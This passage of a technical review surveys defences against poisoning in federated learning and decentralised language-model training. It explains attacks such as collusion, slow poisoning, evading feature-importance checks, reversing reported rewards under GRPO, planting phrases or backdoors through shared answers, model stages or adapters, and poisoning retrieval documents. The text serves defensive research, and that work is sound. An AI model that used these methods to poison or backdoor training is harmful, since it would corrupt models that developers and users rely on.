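The right-hand side is greater than 2 only if $p$ is below 20 per cent. With 30 per cent of devices hostile, it is 1.53, so the average attacker stays above the cut-off. In effect, the attackers' own scores widen the range that looks normal. Singh and colleagues report average scores of 0.42 for hostile devices and 0.89 for honest ones. With those averages and 30 per cent of devices hostile, the cut-off would be at most 0.32, and the average attacker would keep nearly half the weight of an honest device before the adjustment for accuracy.

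The paper's theorem avoids the problem by using the standard deviation of the honest scores alone, which a fog node cannot calculate without knowing which scores are honest. Unless the software sets the cut-off differently, the weighting probably contributes more to the defence than the rejection rule at this level of attack.

### How ZTA-FL performed

The tests simulated 100 devices with uneven data, each holding three types of traffic. The table shows results on a dataset of industrial network traffic. In the attack columns, 30 per cent of devices were hostile. FLAME is a defence that groups similar updates, discards outliers and clips the rest.

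| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, false labels | Accuracy, manipulated gradients | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2% | 67.8% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Krum | 93.8% | 82.4% | 83.9% | 45.2% |
| FLTrust | 96.1% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 15.3% |
| FLAME | 96.4% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 12.8% |
| ZTA-FL | 97.8% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 8.7% |

ZTA-FL had the best result in every column. Under false labels, it beat FLAME by 3.1 percentage points, but it was already 1.4 points ahead without an attack, so less than two points of the lead come from better resistance to poisoning. Each result is the average of five runs, so this is stronger evidence than SHeRAA-FL's single values. The backdoor figures are harder to interpret because the share of hostile devices is 20 per cent in the paper's text but 30 per cent in its comparison table.

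A round of ZTA-FL took 28.2 seconds, 97 per cent longer than with plain averaging. Training each device's model to withstand altered inputs took 6.9 seconds, about half of the extra time. This training mainly protects against evasion, in which an attacker disguises traffic after the model is in use, not against poisoning. The SHAP calculations took 3.1 seconds and attestation took 0.4. Devices sent 34 per cent less data than with plain averaging, but only because ZTA-FL stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, which other systems could also do.

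The paper is less clear about how the time per round grows with the number of devices. It reports that a round took up to 127 seconds with 1,000 devices, but elsewhere states that a round takes less than 30 seconds with 10,000.

Singh and colleagues also give a false acceptance rate below one in ten million. This is the chance of accepting a device with a forged identity, based on the strength of the digital signature. It does not measure how often the system accepts a poisoned update. They emulated the TPM in software, so the tests provide no evidence about physical attacks on the chip. They estimate that a real TPM would add 5 to 15 milliseconds per attestation.

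### Patient attackers, colluding attackers and unusual devices

Singh and colleagues report that their system performs worst against collusion, in which hostile devices coordinate their updates so that their pattern of feature importance starts to look normal. Detection weakens once colluding devices make up more than a quarter of the total. With 40 per cent colluding, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent.

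An attack that changed the model only slightly with each update passed the checks for more than 50 rounds and lowered accuracy by 7.3 per cent. In preliminary tests, adding up the changes in feature importance over time detected such an attack after about 20 rounds, but raised more false alarms. Clean-label backdoors worked 18.4 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the backdoors in the main test.

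Another test used an attacker that knew about the SHAP check and kept its feature importance close to that of the previous model. This attacker reduced accuracy by 12.3 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for an attacker without this restriction. The check therefore limits the damage an informed attacker can do, but that damage is still more than twice that caused by false labels in the main test.

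When data were so uneven that each device had only one class of traffic, the system wrongly rejected 8.2 per cent of honest updates. Every rejection leads to quarantine, so a typical honest device might be quarantined about once every 12 rounds. Singh and colleagues suggest adjusting the cut-off to the unevenness of the data, but a looser cut-off would also make it easier for poisoned updates to pass.

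The fog nodes are another weak point. They receive every update and hold the validation data, but the threat model covers only compromised devices. A compromised fog node could falsify the model for its whole region, because the cloud server combines the fog nodes' results with a simple weighted average.

### Checks that run on the client's own device

SHeRAA-FL and ZTA-FL depend on TPMs, at least in principle. *FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without special hardware by having the server query each device. When a client joins, the server records facts such as its processor speed, memory, fan speed, the size of its data folder and the hashes of randomly chosen examples. In later rounds, it requests some of these facts again. Each answer close enough to the original multiplies the client's trust score by a fixed factor, and each wrong answer divides it by the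 same factor. The server excludes clients whose scores fall too low. Clients can query the server in the same way.

Like any comparison of hashes, this misses data that were false from the start. The device also supplies the answers itself, and nothing proves that the training program used those examples. An honest phone could lose trust by collecting new data, because that would change the size of its folder.

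The server's other defence compares the directions of the clients' updates. For each client, it measures how far its similarity to the others departs from what is typical. If these deviations vary a lot, the server keeps only the clients with the smallest ones. Out of $n$ clients it keeps

$$m=\left\lfloor n\,\frac{\text{median}}{\text{median}+\text{variance}}\right\rfloor$$

where the median and variance are those of the deviations. Suppose 60 honest clients have a deviation of 0.1 and 40 attackers have 0.6. The variance is then 0.06 and the server keeps 62 clients, so nearly all the attackers are out. If the attackers have a deviation of only 0.2, the variance is 0.0024 and the server keeps 97. The rule therefore removes crude attackers and keeps most of the careful ones.

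Moyeen and colleagues tested only crude attacks, which replaced updates with random noise or labels with random false ones. They compared FedChallenger with Stake, a system in which clients vote on updates through a blockchain. With 40 per cent of clients sending noise, FedChallenger outperformed Stake by 0.5 and 1.1 per cent on two image collections, but Stake did better by 2.4 and 9.5 per cent on the other two. Against false labels, FedChallenger did better on all four. All 100 clients ran on one laptop, so the tests could not show whether questions about fan speed or memory help to identify a compromised device in practice.

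*FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues) combines a filter on each client with a reputation system on the server. The filter, called an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the client's data at random points. Unusual examples end up alone after fewer splits than ordinary ones, and the filter removes the most unusual 1 to 5 per cent, a share set in advance. It therefore discards some data even from a clean client and can do little if most of a client's data are poisoned.

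The server then compares each update with the median update. If client $i$'s update is at distance $d_i$ from the median, its score for the round is

$$S_i=1-\frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j}$$

Each client's reputation is a running average of these scores. It determines the client's weight, and the server ignores clients whose reputation is too low. The client farthest from the median always scores 0, even if nobody is attacking. In the earlier example with ten clients, the median is 1, so the attacker's −11 scores 0 and the two clinics that send 5 score 0.67. Without the attacker, the clinics would be farthest from the median and would score 0.

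The tests used three network traffic datasets and at least 100 clients per round, with 10 to 40 per cent of them poisoned. At 40 per cent, FLIFRA's F1-scores were 92.9 to 94.9 per cent, compared with 82.7 to 85.7 for plain averaging. The server's reputation system without the client filter scored 89.4 to 92.3. On one dataset, the WeiDetect defence, which uses trusted validation data, scored 93.3 per cent, slightly better than FLIFRA.

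On one dataset, FLIFRA took 40 rounds of 2.2 minutes each, or 88 minutes in total, while plain averaging took 50 rounds of 1.2 minutes, or 60 minutes in total. Anley and colleagues argue that FLIFRA's faster learning offsets its longer rounds, but here it made up for only part of the extra time.

A more serious problem is that the client filter runs on the compromised device, which the threat model puts under the attacker's full control, so the attacker could switch it off. The filter therefore helps when someone has tampered with an honest client's data, but only the reputation system defends against a dishonest client.

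### When one layer hides what another needs to see

A system with more layers does not always work as a whole. *Secure Cross-Cloud Federated Learning* (2026) proposes six layers for organisations that use different cloud providers. Clients add privacy noise to their updates and supply zero-knowledge proofs that they computed the updates correctly. The system groups similar updates to find Sybil accounts, filters out statistical outliers, sums the updates under encryption and records events on a blockchain.

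According to its public summary, the architecture cut the loss of accuracy from 60 to 12 per cent when half the participants were hostile. With 30 per cent poisoning, the model kept 81 per cent accuracy. The layers added about 3.2 MB of communication per round.

Several of these layers need to compare updates, which the encryption is meant to hide. The encryption scheme, Paillier, lets a server add encrypted numbers but not compare them. Someone must therefore see the updates before encryption, or the clients must prove that their updates would pass the filter. Li and colleagues showed with their RING attack that the noise could also help an attacker.

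Zhou (2026), in *Security and Privacy Protection Methods for Federated Learning for Big Data*, describes a system with a similar conflict. Clients split their updates into secret shares so that the server learns only the total, yet the poisoning defence requires the server to keep a history of each client's gradients and group them to find attackers. The system also has a repair layer, which the others lack. After identifying a malicious client, the server uses the stored gradients to remove that client's influence from the model without retraining it from scratch. The poisoning defence kept accuracy at 69.7 per cent with 24 per cent poisoning.

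Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why such conflicts are common. Robust rules often sort or compare updates, then act on the result. Under encryption or in a zero-knowledge proof, the calculation must take the same steps whatever the numbers are, to avoid revealing that result. Even comparing two values then takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore chose to protect against hostile clients and a dishonest server, and did not address hiding updates from the server.

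In their system, each client publishes a commitment to its model. The server compares the direction of each model with the direction of their sum, excludes models below a set similarity and takes a weighted average of the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it followed these steps, which anyone can check. The server therefore cannot secretly drop an honest client or replace the result. None of the other designs' filters provide this protection.

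Poisoning reduced accuracy by less than 4 per cent on average, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The proofs also hide which clients the server excluded, so it is harder for an attacker to learn the limit. But this also means an honest clinic with unusual patients would not find out that the server had excluded it.

The designs differ as much in whom they require people to trust as in the number of layers they cover:

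| Design | Layers covered | Parties that must be honest | Attacks tested | Attacks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHeRAA-FL | Data, local training, communication, aggregation | The global server and the local aggregators | False labels, forged updates, backdoors, synthetic data | Hostile local aggregators; attacks that start after the rule is final |
| ZTA-FL | Local training, communication, aggregation | The fog nodes, the cloud server and the TPM's maker | False labels, manipulated gradients, backdoors, collusion, slow poisoning | Hostile fog nodes; physical attacks on a TPM |
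| FedChallenger | Data, local training, communication, aggregation | The server, and each client when it joins | Random noise, random false labels | Backdoors; clients that are hostile from the start |
| FLIFRA | Data, aggregation | The server, and the client for the filter to work | Data poisoning on 10–40% of clients | Clients that switch off the filter; backdoor success |
| *Secure Cross-Cloud Federated Learning* | Local training, communication, aggregation | Whoever can decrypt or inspect the updates | Poisoning, with up to half the participants hostile | No backdoor results in the public summary |
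| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Aggregation, including a dishonest server | The server for privacy, and at least half the clients | Several poisoning attacks | A server that studies clients' updates |

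## How is language-model training protected when strangers contribute over the internet?

The designs described so far let organisations or phone users train together without sharing their data. Other projects have plenty of public data but too few processors, so they invite strangers to contribute computing power over the internet, often for payment. The organisers may know a contributor only by an online handle or a cryptographic address. Their models are also far larger than the image classifiers in most federated learning experiments.

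In some of these projects, contributors send gradients, much as in federated learning. In others, they send text that the model has generated, which becomes training data. If no contributor's computer can hold the whole model, they send activations, the intermediate results that one part of a neural network passes to the next.

Cheating is easier to detect when the data are public, because anyone with the model and the data can repeat a stranger's calculation. Repeating everything would double the work, so these systems check a random sample or use a test that takes less computation.

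### Peers that repeat one another's work

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) proposed an early system of this kind, with no trusted server, in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. In each step, a public random number determines which examples each participant, or peer, must use. Each peer computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it before the peers combine their gradients.

The peers then randomly choose some of the group as validators and randomly assign each validator one peer to check. The validator repeats that peer's calculation instead of doing its own. If the results differ, the validator accuses the peer, and everyone else repeats the calculation. The group then bans the peer if the accusation is correct, or the validator if it is false.

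An attacker can still do harm before a validator catches it, so the peers combine gradients by centred clipping. To save bandwidth, each peer combines one slice of everyone's gradients. The correct result $x$ for a slice satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i-x\rVert}\Big)=0$$

where $g_i$ is the slice from peer $i$ and $\tau$ is the clipping limit. The peer responsible for the slice commits to $x$, and only then do the peers draw a random direction. Each of them publishes how far its own term in the sum points in that direction. If the published numbers do not add up to zero, somebody has cheated.

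In the main test, 7 of 16 peers were hostile. With one validator per step, an honest validator has about a 4 per cent chance of checking a given attacker in each step. An attacker that cheats in 100 consecutive steps has about a 2 per cent chance of escaping. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the first attack. With one validator, the model recovered from every attack except one that stayed within the natural spread of the gradients. Using two validators, which took an eighth of the group's computing power, stopped that attack as well.

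Gorbunov and colleagues also suggest a defence against Sybil attacks. A newcomer has to compute correct gradients for some time before its gradients count towards training, so posing as 100 peers takes the computing power of 100 peers.

The system requires every peer to have all the data and to exchange gradients in every step, and this exchange is slow for large models on home connections. The hashes also match only if the repeated calculation gives exactly the same result, so rounding differences between processors could make an honest peer fail the check.

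### From the trainer's weights to a stranger's answer

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, avoided sending gradients over the internet when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters described in a technical report of the same name (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). It started from an existing open model, QwQ-32B, and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The 285,000 problems covered mathematics and programming and had answers that software could check.

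Strangers' computers, called workers, generated the attempts, and Prime Intellect's own computers did the training. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them.

A new worker registers its cryptographic address on a shared ledger and waits for a signed invitation. It then downloads the model's current weights from relay servers that the company trusts. The 62 GB of weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the workers. Each worker hashes its copy, compares the result with a reference hash from the trainer, and discards the copy if they differ. This catches damaged downloads, but the reference hash travels through the same relays, so an intruder on a relay might be able to replace both the weights and the hash. Honest workers would then fail later checks.

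Workers cannot choose their problems. The software selects them at random from a starting number, or seed:

$$\text{seed}=\text{worker's address}\times\text{step}+\text{number of submissions in this step}$$

Anyone can recalculate the seed and see which problems the worker should have attempted. This stops workers from picking easy problems or resubmitting old ones.

The worker generates answers, scores them and uploads the file. Each round of training used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a small penalty for missing a requested length. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same problem. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

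$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and leaving length aside, each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

### How TOPLOC recognises a model

A worker could save money by using a smaller model, or do harm by using an altered one. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect either substitution. Before producing each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the final hidden state. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, would compute different numbers.

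For every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state and records their positions $i_j$ and values $v_j$. To save space, it stores them as a polynomial $P$, calculated in modular arithmetic, with

$$P(i_j \bmod m)=v_j\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,128$$

The modulus $m$ gives every position a different remainder. The polynomial has 128 two-byte coefficients, and the whole record takes 258 bytes.

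A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. The validator finds the 128 largest numbers again and compares them with the record. Unlike an ordinary hash, TOPLOC allows for small rounding differences. Computers store each of these numbers much like scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a separate part for its digits. The validator rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much on average.

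In tests, honest workers with different processors and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to the model, even a short one to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, though Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a model or its instructions to be much harder to detect. Producing the record slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1 per cent. By comparison, Ong and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof for one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days to produce.

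However, the record only shows that the right model has read the text, so a worker could write an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the right one to get a valid record. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a check on the tokens themselves. A model usually gives high probabilities to the tokens it chooses, but text from a smaller model contains an extra cluster of tokens to which the larger model gives very low probabilities. The validator also checks that an answer either reached the maximum length or ended at a plausible point, since a worker could save money by stopping early.

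### What the trainer filters and what a cheat loses

The trainer uses only files that pass the checks. It also drops problems on which every answer earned the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. It calculates each token's probability itself instead of relying on the workers' figures, and it limits how much any single token or training step can change the model. These limits are meant to keep training stable. They also reduce the effect of a harmful batch, but they apply regardless of what the answers say.

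If a file fails, the system removes the worker from the pool and "slashes" it, which in blockchain systems usually means taking some of a deposit. Validators check only a random sample, so the penalty has to make up for the cheating they miss. Suppose they check a share $q$ of files, a fake that gets through earns the cheat $g$, and a cheat who is caught loses $L$. Cheating does not pay if

$$qL>(1-q)g$$

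If validators check one file in ten, deterring a cheat requires the loss from being caught to be more than nine times the gain from going undetected. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give these amounts, and the network was still a test version. Removal from the pool is a weak penalty if a cheat can return under a new address for free. Even a large deposit mainly deters people who want money, because someone who wants to damage the model may be willing to lose the deposit.

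INTELLECT-2 has protection at every layer. The seed determines which problems a worker uses, TOPLOC and the token checks check the worker's calculation, hashes check the weights in transit, and a trusted trainer controls the updates. The trained model scored 78.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, but was slightly worse at following instructions. These results show that the system can train a model with strangers' help, but the company did not test it against deliberate attackers.

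The rewards look like a weak point because workers score their own answers and the validators only check that the reported values lie within set bounds. A worker that swapped the ones and zeros would reverse the sign of every advantage. In the example, correct answers would get −1.73 and wrong ones 0.58, so the model would learn to avoid correct answers. The company could prevent this by rescoring a sample of the answers. This takes little compute for mathematics, but for programming problems it means running strangers' code.

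### When the right model supplies harmful answers

A correctly rewarded answer can also teach the model something harmful. The reward depends on the final result, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the answer. If a correct solution includes an unwanted sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this weakness in *Hail to the Thief*. Four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, one of them hostile, trained together on school mathematics or programming by exchanging answers. Each round used 32 problems with 12 answers each, and the researchers ran every experiment five times. They measured how often the honest models picked up the unwanted behaviour and tried two defences. The first rejects an answer if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second uses a separate 14-billion-parameter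 model to judge whether each answer is correct and free of malicious content.

| Unwanted behaviour | Without a defence | With the token check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| One false sum | About 90% | Not prevented | Learned at first, unlearned after round 50 |
| Unneeded outside code | Over 50% | Prevented | Prevented |
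| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the normal length | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The irrelevant phrase spread in only about 40 rounds. The token check missed the false sum because a small model might well have made the same mistake. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the genuine model. The attacker had selected them from many attempts.

The judge accepted less than 4 per cent of the answers with an irrelevant phrase or a false sum, but it also rejected 25 per cent of correct honest solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96 per cent of the honest solutions, but also 37 per cent of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, and they warn that an answer might contain text designed to fool the judge.

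GRPO may partly explain why the false sum spread even though the judge accepted only 1.5 per cent of such answers. If the attacker writes all 12 answers to a problem, the judge accepts at least one of them about one time in six. If it accepts exactly one, that answer is the only one with a reward, so its advantage is 3.3, much higher than that of a correct answer in a group where most are correct.

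The danger therefore depends on whether one participant writes the whole group of answers to a problem. When each participant answered problems it chose itself, the false sum spread almost as well with a smaller share of attackers. Attacks failed at very low hostile shares when participants split the answers to each problem among themselves. INTELLECT-2's seed prevents workers from choosing problems that suit an attack. But its workers report advantages, which they can calculate only from a whole group, so one worker presumably writes all 16 answers to a problem.

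INTELLECT-2's other checks would probably stop some of these attacks. The token check tests for an overall pattern, so it might miss a short phrase in an answer of several thousand tokens. The length penalty should discourage needlessly long answers, since an answer 2,000 tokens over the requested length loses 0.6 points if the worker reports its reward honestly.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter check for networks in which everyone runs the same model. If all processors rounded numbers identically and the random choices behind each answer were public, a validator could regenerate each answer and reject any that didn't match exactly. The organiser would also have to assign those random choices, because an attacker who controlled them could generate many genuine answers and submit the most harmful one.

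### Sending gradients and activations in 2026

In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe what they say is the largest model that strangers have trained together from scratch over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed, each with eight or more high-end processors, and a blockchain coordinated their rewards. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center conclude in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) that frontier training remains concentrated.

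Participants in Covenant-72B send compressed updates, and a validator decides which ones to use. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced the method, called Gauntlet, and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in a run that anyone could join without approval. The validator applies a participant's update and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with that on other text. An update that helps more with the other text gets a negative score, because the participant may have copied someone else's work.

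The system also scales updates relative to their median length, so an unusually large one cannot dominate. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The system could accept at most 20 per round, so it sometimes rejected good updates as well as bad ones.

Gauntlet rewards useful work without repeating it, so it needs less computation than Gorbunov and colleagues' method but is also less exact. An update could improve predictions on ordinary text and still contain a backdoor. Repeating the work would expose an update that wasn't computed from the assigned text, but it wouldn't expose poison in the text itself, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. Lidin and colleagues report accuracy and participation but no tests with deliberate attackers.

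Ordinary home computers cannot hold a large language model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the model into stages and gives each contributor only one. Text enters the first stage, activations pass through the others in order, and gradients return in reverse order. The company Pluralis used the system to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training was 63 per cent as efficient as in a data centre.

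Several contributors hold copies of each stage and regularly average their weights. Only Pluralis's own machines calculate these averages, mainly so that an unreliable contributor cannot interrupt them. A newcomer with outdated weights has no influence on the average for its first 500 steps. This delay resembles Gorbunov and colleagues' trial period, but its purpose is to let the newcomer catch up.

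A gatekeeper also verifies each contributor's software package. This matters because contributors count their own examples and, as in federated averaging, could gain influence by exaggerating the count. Unless protected hardware backs the verification, someone who controls the machine might pass the check and then run different code.

A contributor who holds a single stage of a model can plant a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker that held a middle stage while others fine-tuned the model. The attacker succeeded without controlling the training data or the rest of the model, and the backdoor still worked in 60 per cent of cases after later safety training. *SENTINEL* (2026), unrelated to the attestation system of the same name, presents a way to verify the work of individual stages. The method detected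 various attacks with F1-scores above 90 per cent in networks of more than a hundred workers.

Organisations that cannot pool their data face a similar problem when they fine-tune a language model together without a server. They exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* that one hostile participant could backdoor other participants' adapters, even those never trained on a poisoned example. The affected models then refused any prompt that contained the trigger. In the proposed defence, CHORUS, each participant compares how its neighbours' adapters behave with how its own behaves, and rejects suspicious ones before combining the rest. Participants need no shared test data or knowledge of the trigger, but each has to trust its own adapter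 as the reference.

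## Does adding layers add protection?

Researchers who combine several defences usually report how well the whole system works, which does not show what each layer contributes. An ablation measures each contribution by adding or removing one component at a time. Singh and colleagues ran one on ZTA-FL, their intrusion detector for industrial equipment. They started from plain averaging, added each of the system's three main components alone, and then combined all three.

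| Components | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, poisoning | Accuracy, disguised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Attestation alone | 94.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Robust aggregation alone | 97.1% | 91.4% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial training alone | 96.8% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| All three | 97.8% | 93.2% | 89.3% |

Adversarial training uses deliberately altered inputs, mainly so that the model can recognise the disguised traffic in the last column.

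Singh and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the components work better together than their separate results would suggest. Under poisoning, the components gained 0.3, 23.6 and 4.5 points separately, a total of 28.4, but the full system gained only 25.4. The sum of the separate gains also exceeds the joint gain in the other two columns.

Adding up the accuracy gains in points is a harsh test, because once one component has removed most of the errors, the others have fewer left to remove. It may be fairer to compare the share of errors each component removes. Plain averaging had an error of 32.2 per cent under poisoning. Robust aggregation alone removed 73 per cent of those errors, adversarial training alone 14 per cent and attestation alone 1 per cent. If each component removed the same share of whatever errors the others left, the full system would have an accuracy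 of 92.7 per cent. Its actual accuracy was 93.2 per cent, and the difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs. The components therefore seem to work about as well together as independent ones would.

Robust aggregation provides nearly all of the protection against poisoning. Adding the other two components raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the ablation cannot show which of them was responsible because it did not test any combination of just two components.

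### Why attestation scored so low

The poisoning figures match those from the test in which 30 per cent of devices gave false labels. These devices presumably ran the approved software, so attestation had nothing to detect. In a separate test, attestation caught every impostor and every replayed message, and wrongly rejected 0.003 per cent of genuine devices.

Attestation matters because robust aggregation depends on the share of hostile devices, and the system is designed for less than half. In the ablation, 30 of 100 devices are hostile. If the attacker could add 60 fake devices, 90 of 160 would be hostile, or 56 per cent. Attestation keeps the share at 30 per cent by blocking the fake devices. Measuring its contribution would require an attack that combines false labels with fake devices.

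### When one failure defeats every layer

Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attacks the attacker uses a stolen device identity that defeats every layer at once. If $c$ is the share of such attacks and each of $k$ layers misses a share $m$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

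$$P=c+(1-c)\,m^{k}$$

| Number of layers | Independent failures | With a stolen identity in 5% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

If some attacks use a stolen identity, adding a fourth layer makes almost no difference, but halving the number of those attacks would cut the total for three layers from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent. This calculation may be optimistic because it treats attacks as random, whereas an attacker who finds that a stolen identity works will use it every time.

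In real systems, a single failure can defeat several layers of defense at once. An intruder who controls a hospital's computer may be able to falsify its data records, switch off its local filter and sign a poisoned update with its genuine key. A label that was false from the start gets through a hash check, attestation, a zero-knowledge proof of training and an encrypted connection. Shared reference data are another weak point. In ZTA-FL, the regional servers use the same validation data to examine how each model reaches its predictions and measure its accuracy, so anyone who corrupted those data could distort both checks.

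### Testing every combination

A factorial test tries every combination of layers, so $k$ layers require $2^k$ tests and three layers require eight. ZTA-FL's ablation covers five of the eight combinations and leaves out the three that use exactly two layers.

Testing layers one at a time can make a good defence look ineffective. In Severi and colleagues' text task, neither frequent sampling of useful clients nor norm clipping helped much alone against an attack that combined blocking and poisoning, but using both restored the lost accuracy.

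*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on document retrieval, shows how to do this with three layers. The system it tests answers questions about UK building regulations by searching official documents and a graph of facts extracted from them, then passing the results to a language model. The attacker could only add documents, and planted five for each of 72 questions, with false claims about when a rule applies.

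The retrieval layer lowers the ranking of passages from documents not on an approved list. The graph layer removes facts that contradict a table of official values. The generation layer compares each sentence of the answer with its cited sources and withholds any answer it cannot confirm. The thesis reports three runs of every combination. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's claim and omitted the correct value.

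| Layers in use | Attack succeeded | Refused to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

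When each layer was used alone, the retrieval layer raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points, the graph layer raised it by 2.8 points, and the generation layer lowered it by 37.5 points. If these effects added up, the full system would have answered 50.9 per cent of questions correctly, but it answered only 16.7 per cent correctly.

The thesis measures how two layers affect each other by comparing what one adds with and without the other. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, the interaction between the retrieval layer $R$ and the generation layer $G$ is

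$$I=(a_{RG}-a_{G})-(a_{R}-a_{\text{none}})=14.8-43.5=-28.7\text{ points}$$

A positive result would mean synergy, and zero would mean that the effects add up. Here the layers interfere because the generation layer withholds many of the correct answers that the retrieval layer makes possible.

Both combinations that stopped every attack refused more than three-quarters of the questions. The generation layer also cut accuracy on unattacked questions by 58 to 74 points. The retrieval layer alone gave five times as many correct answers as the full system, even though the full system looks best when judged only by attack success. A filter in federated learning could be similarly misleading if it rejects so many updates that it removes rare honest data along with the poison. Tests should therefore also report how many honest updates a defence rejects and how accurate the model remains on rare classes.

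The thesis also found an unforeseen cause of failure common to all three layers. When the system builds its graph, it writes descriptions that merge text from several documents without recording which ones, and none of the layers inspects these descriptions. With the retrieval layer on, no planted passage reached the language model, but 5 of 216 attacks still succeeded. For two questions of this kind, the model's full input was recorded, and the false claim was in the descriptions every time.

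A strong layer can hide weaknesses in the others. The thesis tested an attack designed against each layer, and none succeeded when all three layers were on. This is little evidence of how well the graph and generation layers work, because the retrieval layer had already removed every planted passage. The thesis therefore repeated the attacks with only the generation layer on. The attack designed for that layer still did no better than an ordinary one, though the test could have detected only a large improvement.

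These results come from one system, one language model and 72 questions, and the graph layer's effects were smaller than the variation between runs. Each extra layer also doubles the number of combinations to test, so the six-layer design for cross-cloud training would need 64 runs for each attack. At a minimum, researchers could test each layer alone and then the full system with each layer removed in turn, which would take fewer runs.

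### The case for simple defences

Extra layers are worth having only if a system faces attacks that simpler defences cannot handle. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large production systems rarely face such attacks. Based partly on the cost of controlling devices, they estimate that an attacker could realistically control 0.1 per cent of them for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. At their price of about 25 dollars a phone, controlling 0.01 per cent of Gboard's billion installations would cost 2.5 million dollars, and 20 per cent would cost 5 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone able to do all this could earn more from stolen passwords or ransomware.

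At these shares of hostile clients, norm clipping, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all kept the loss of accuracy to 1 per cent or less. Even with 1 per cent of clients hostile, the loss of accuracy stayed below 1 per cent in most tests. Over a very long run of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients sending forged updates, clipping lost up to 5 per cent accuracy, while the other two rules were unaffected. On two of the three datasets, capping the number of examples per client made data poisoning almost harmless even with plain averaging.

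The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much plain averaging loses without such help. For handwritten characters, its introduction reports a loss of 10 points from model poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, but its results section reports about 2 and 5, respectively.

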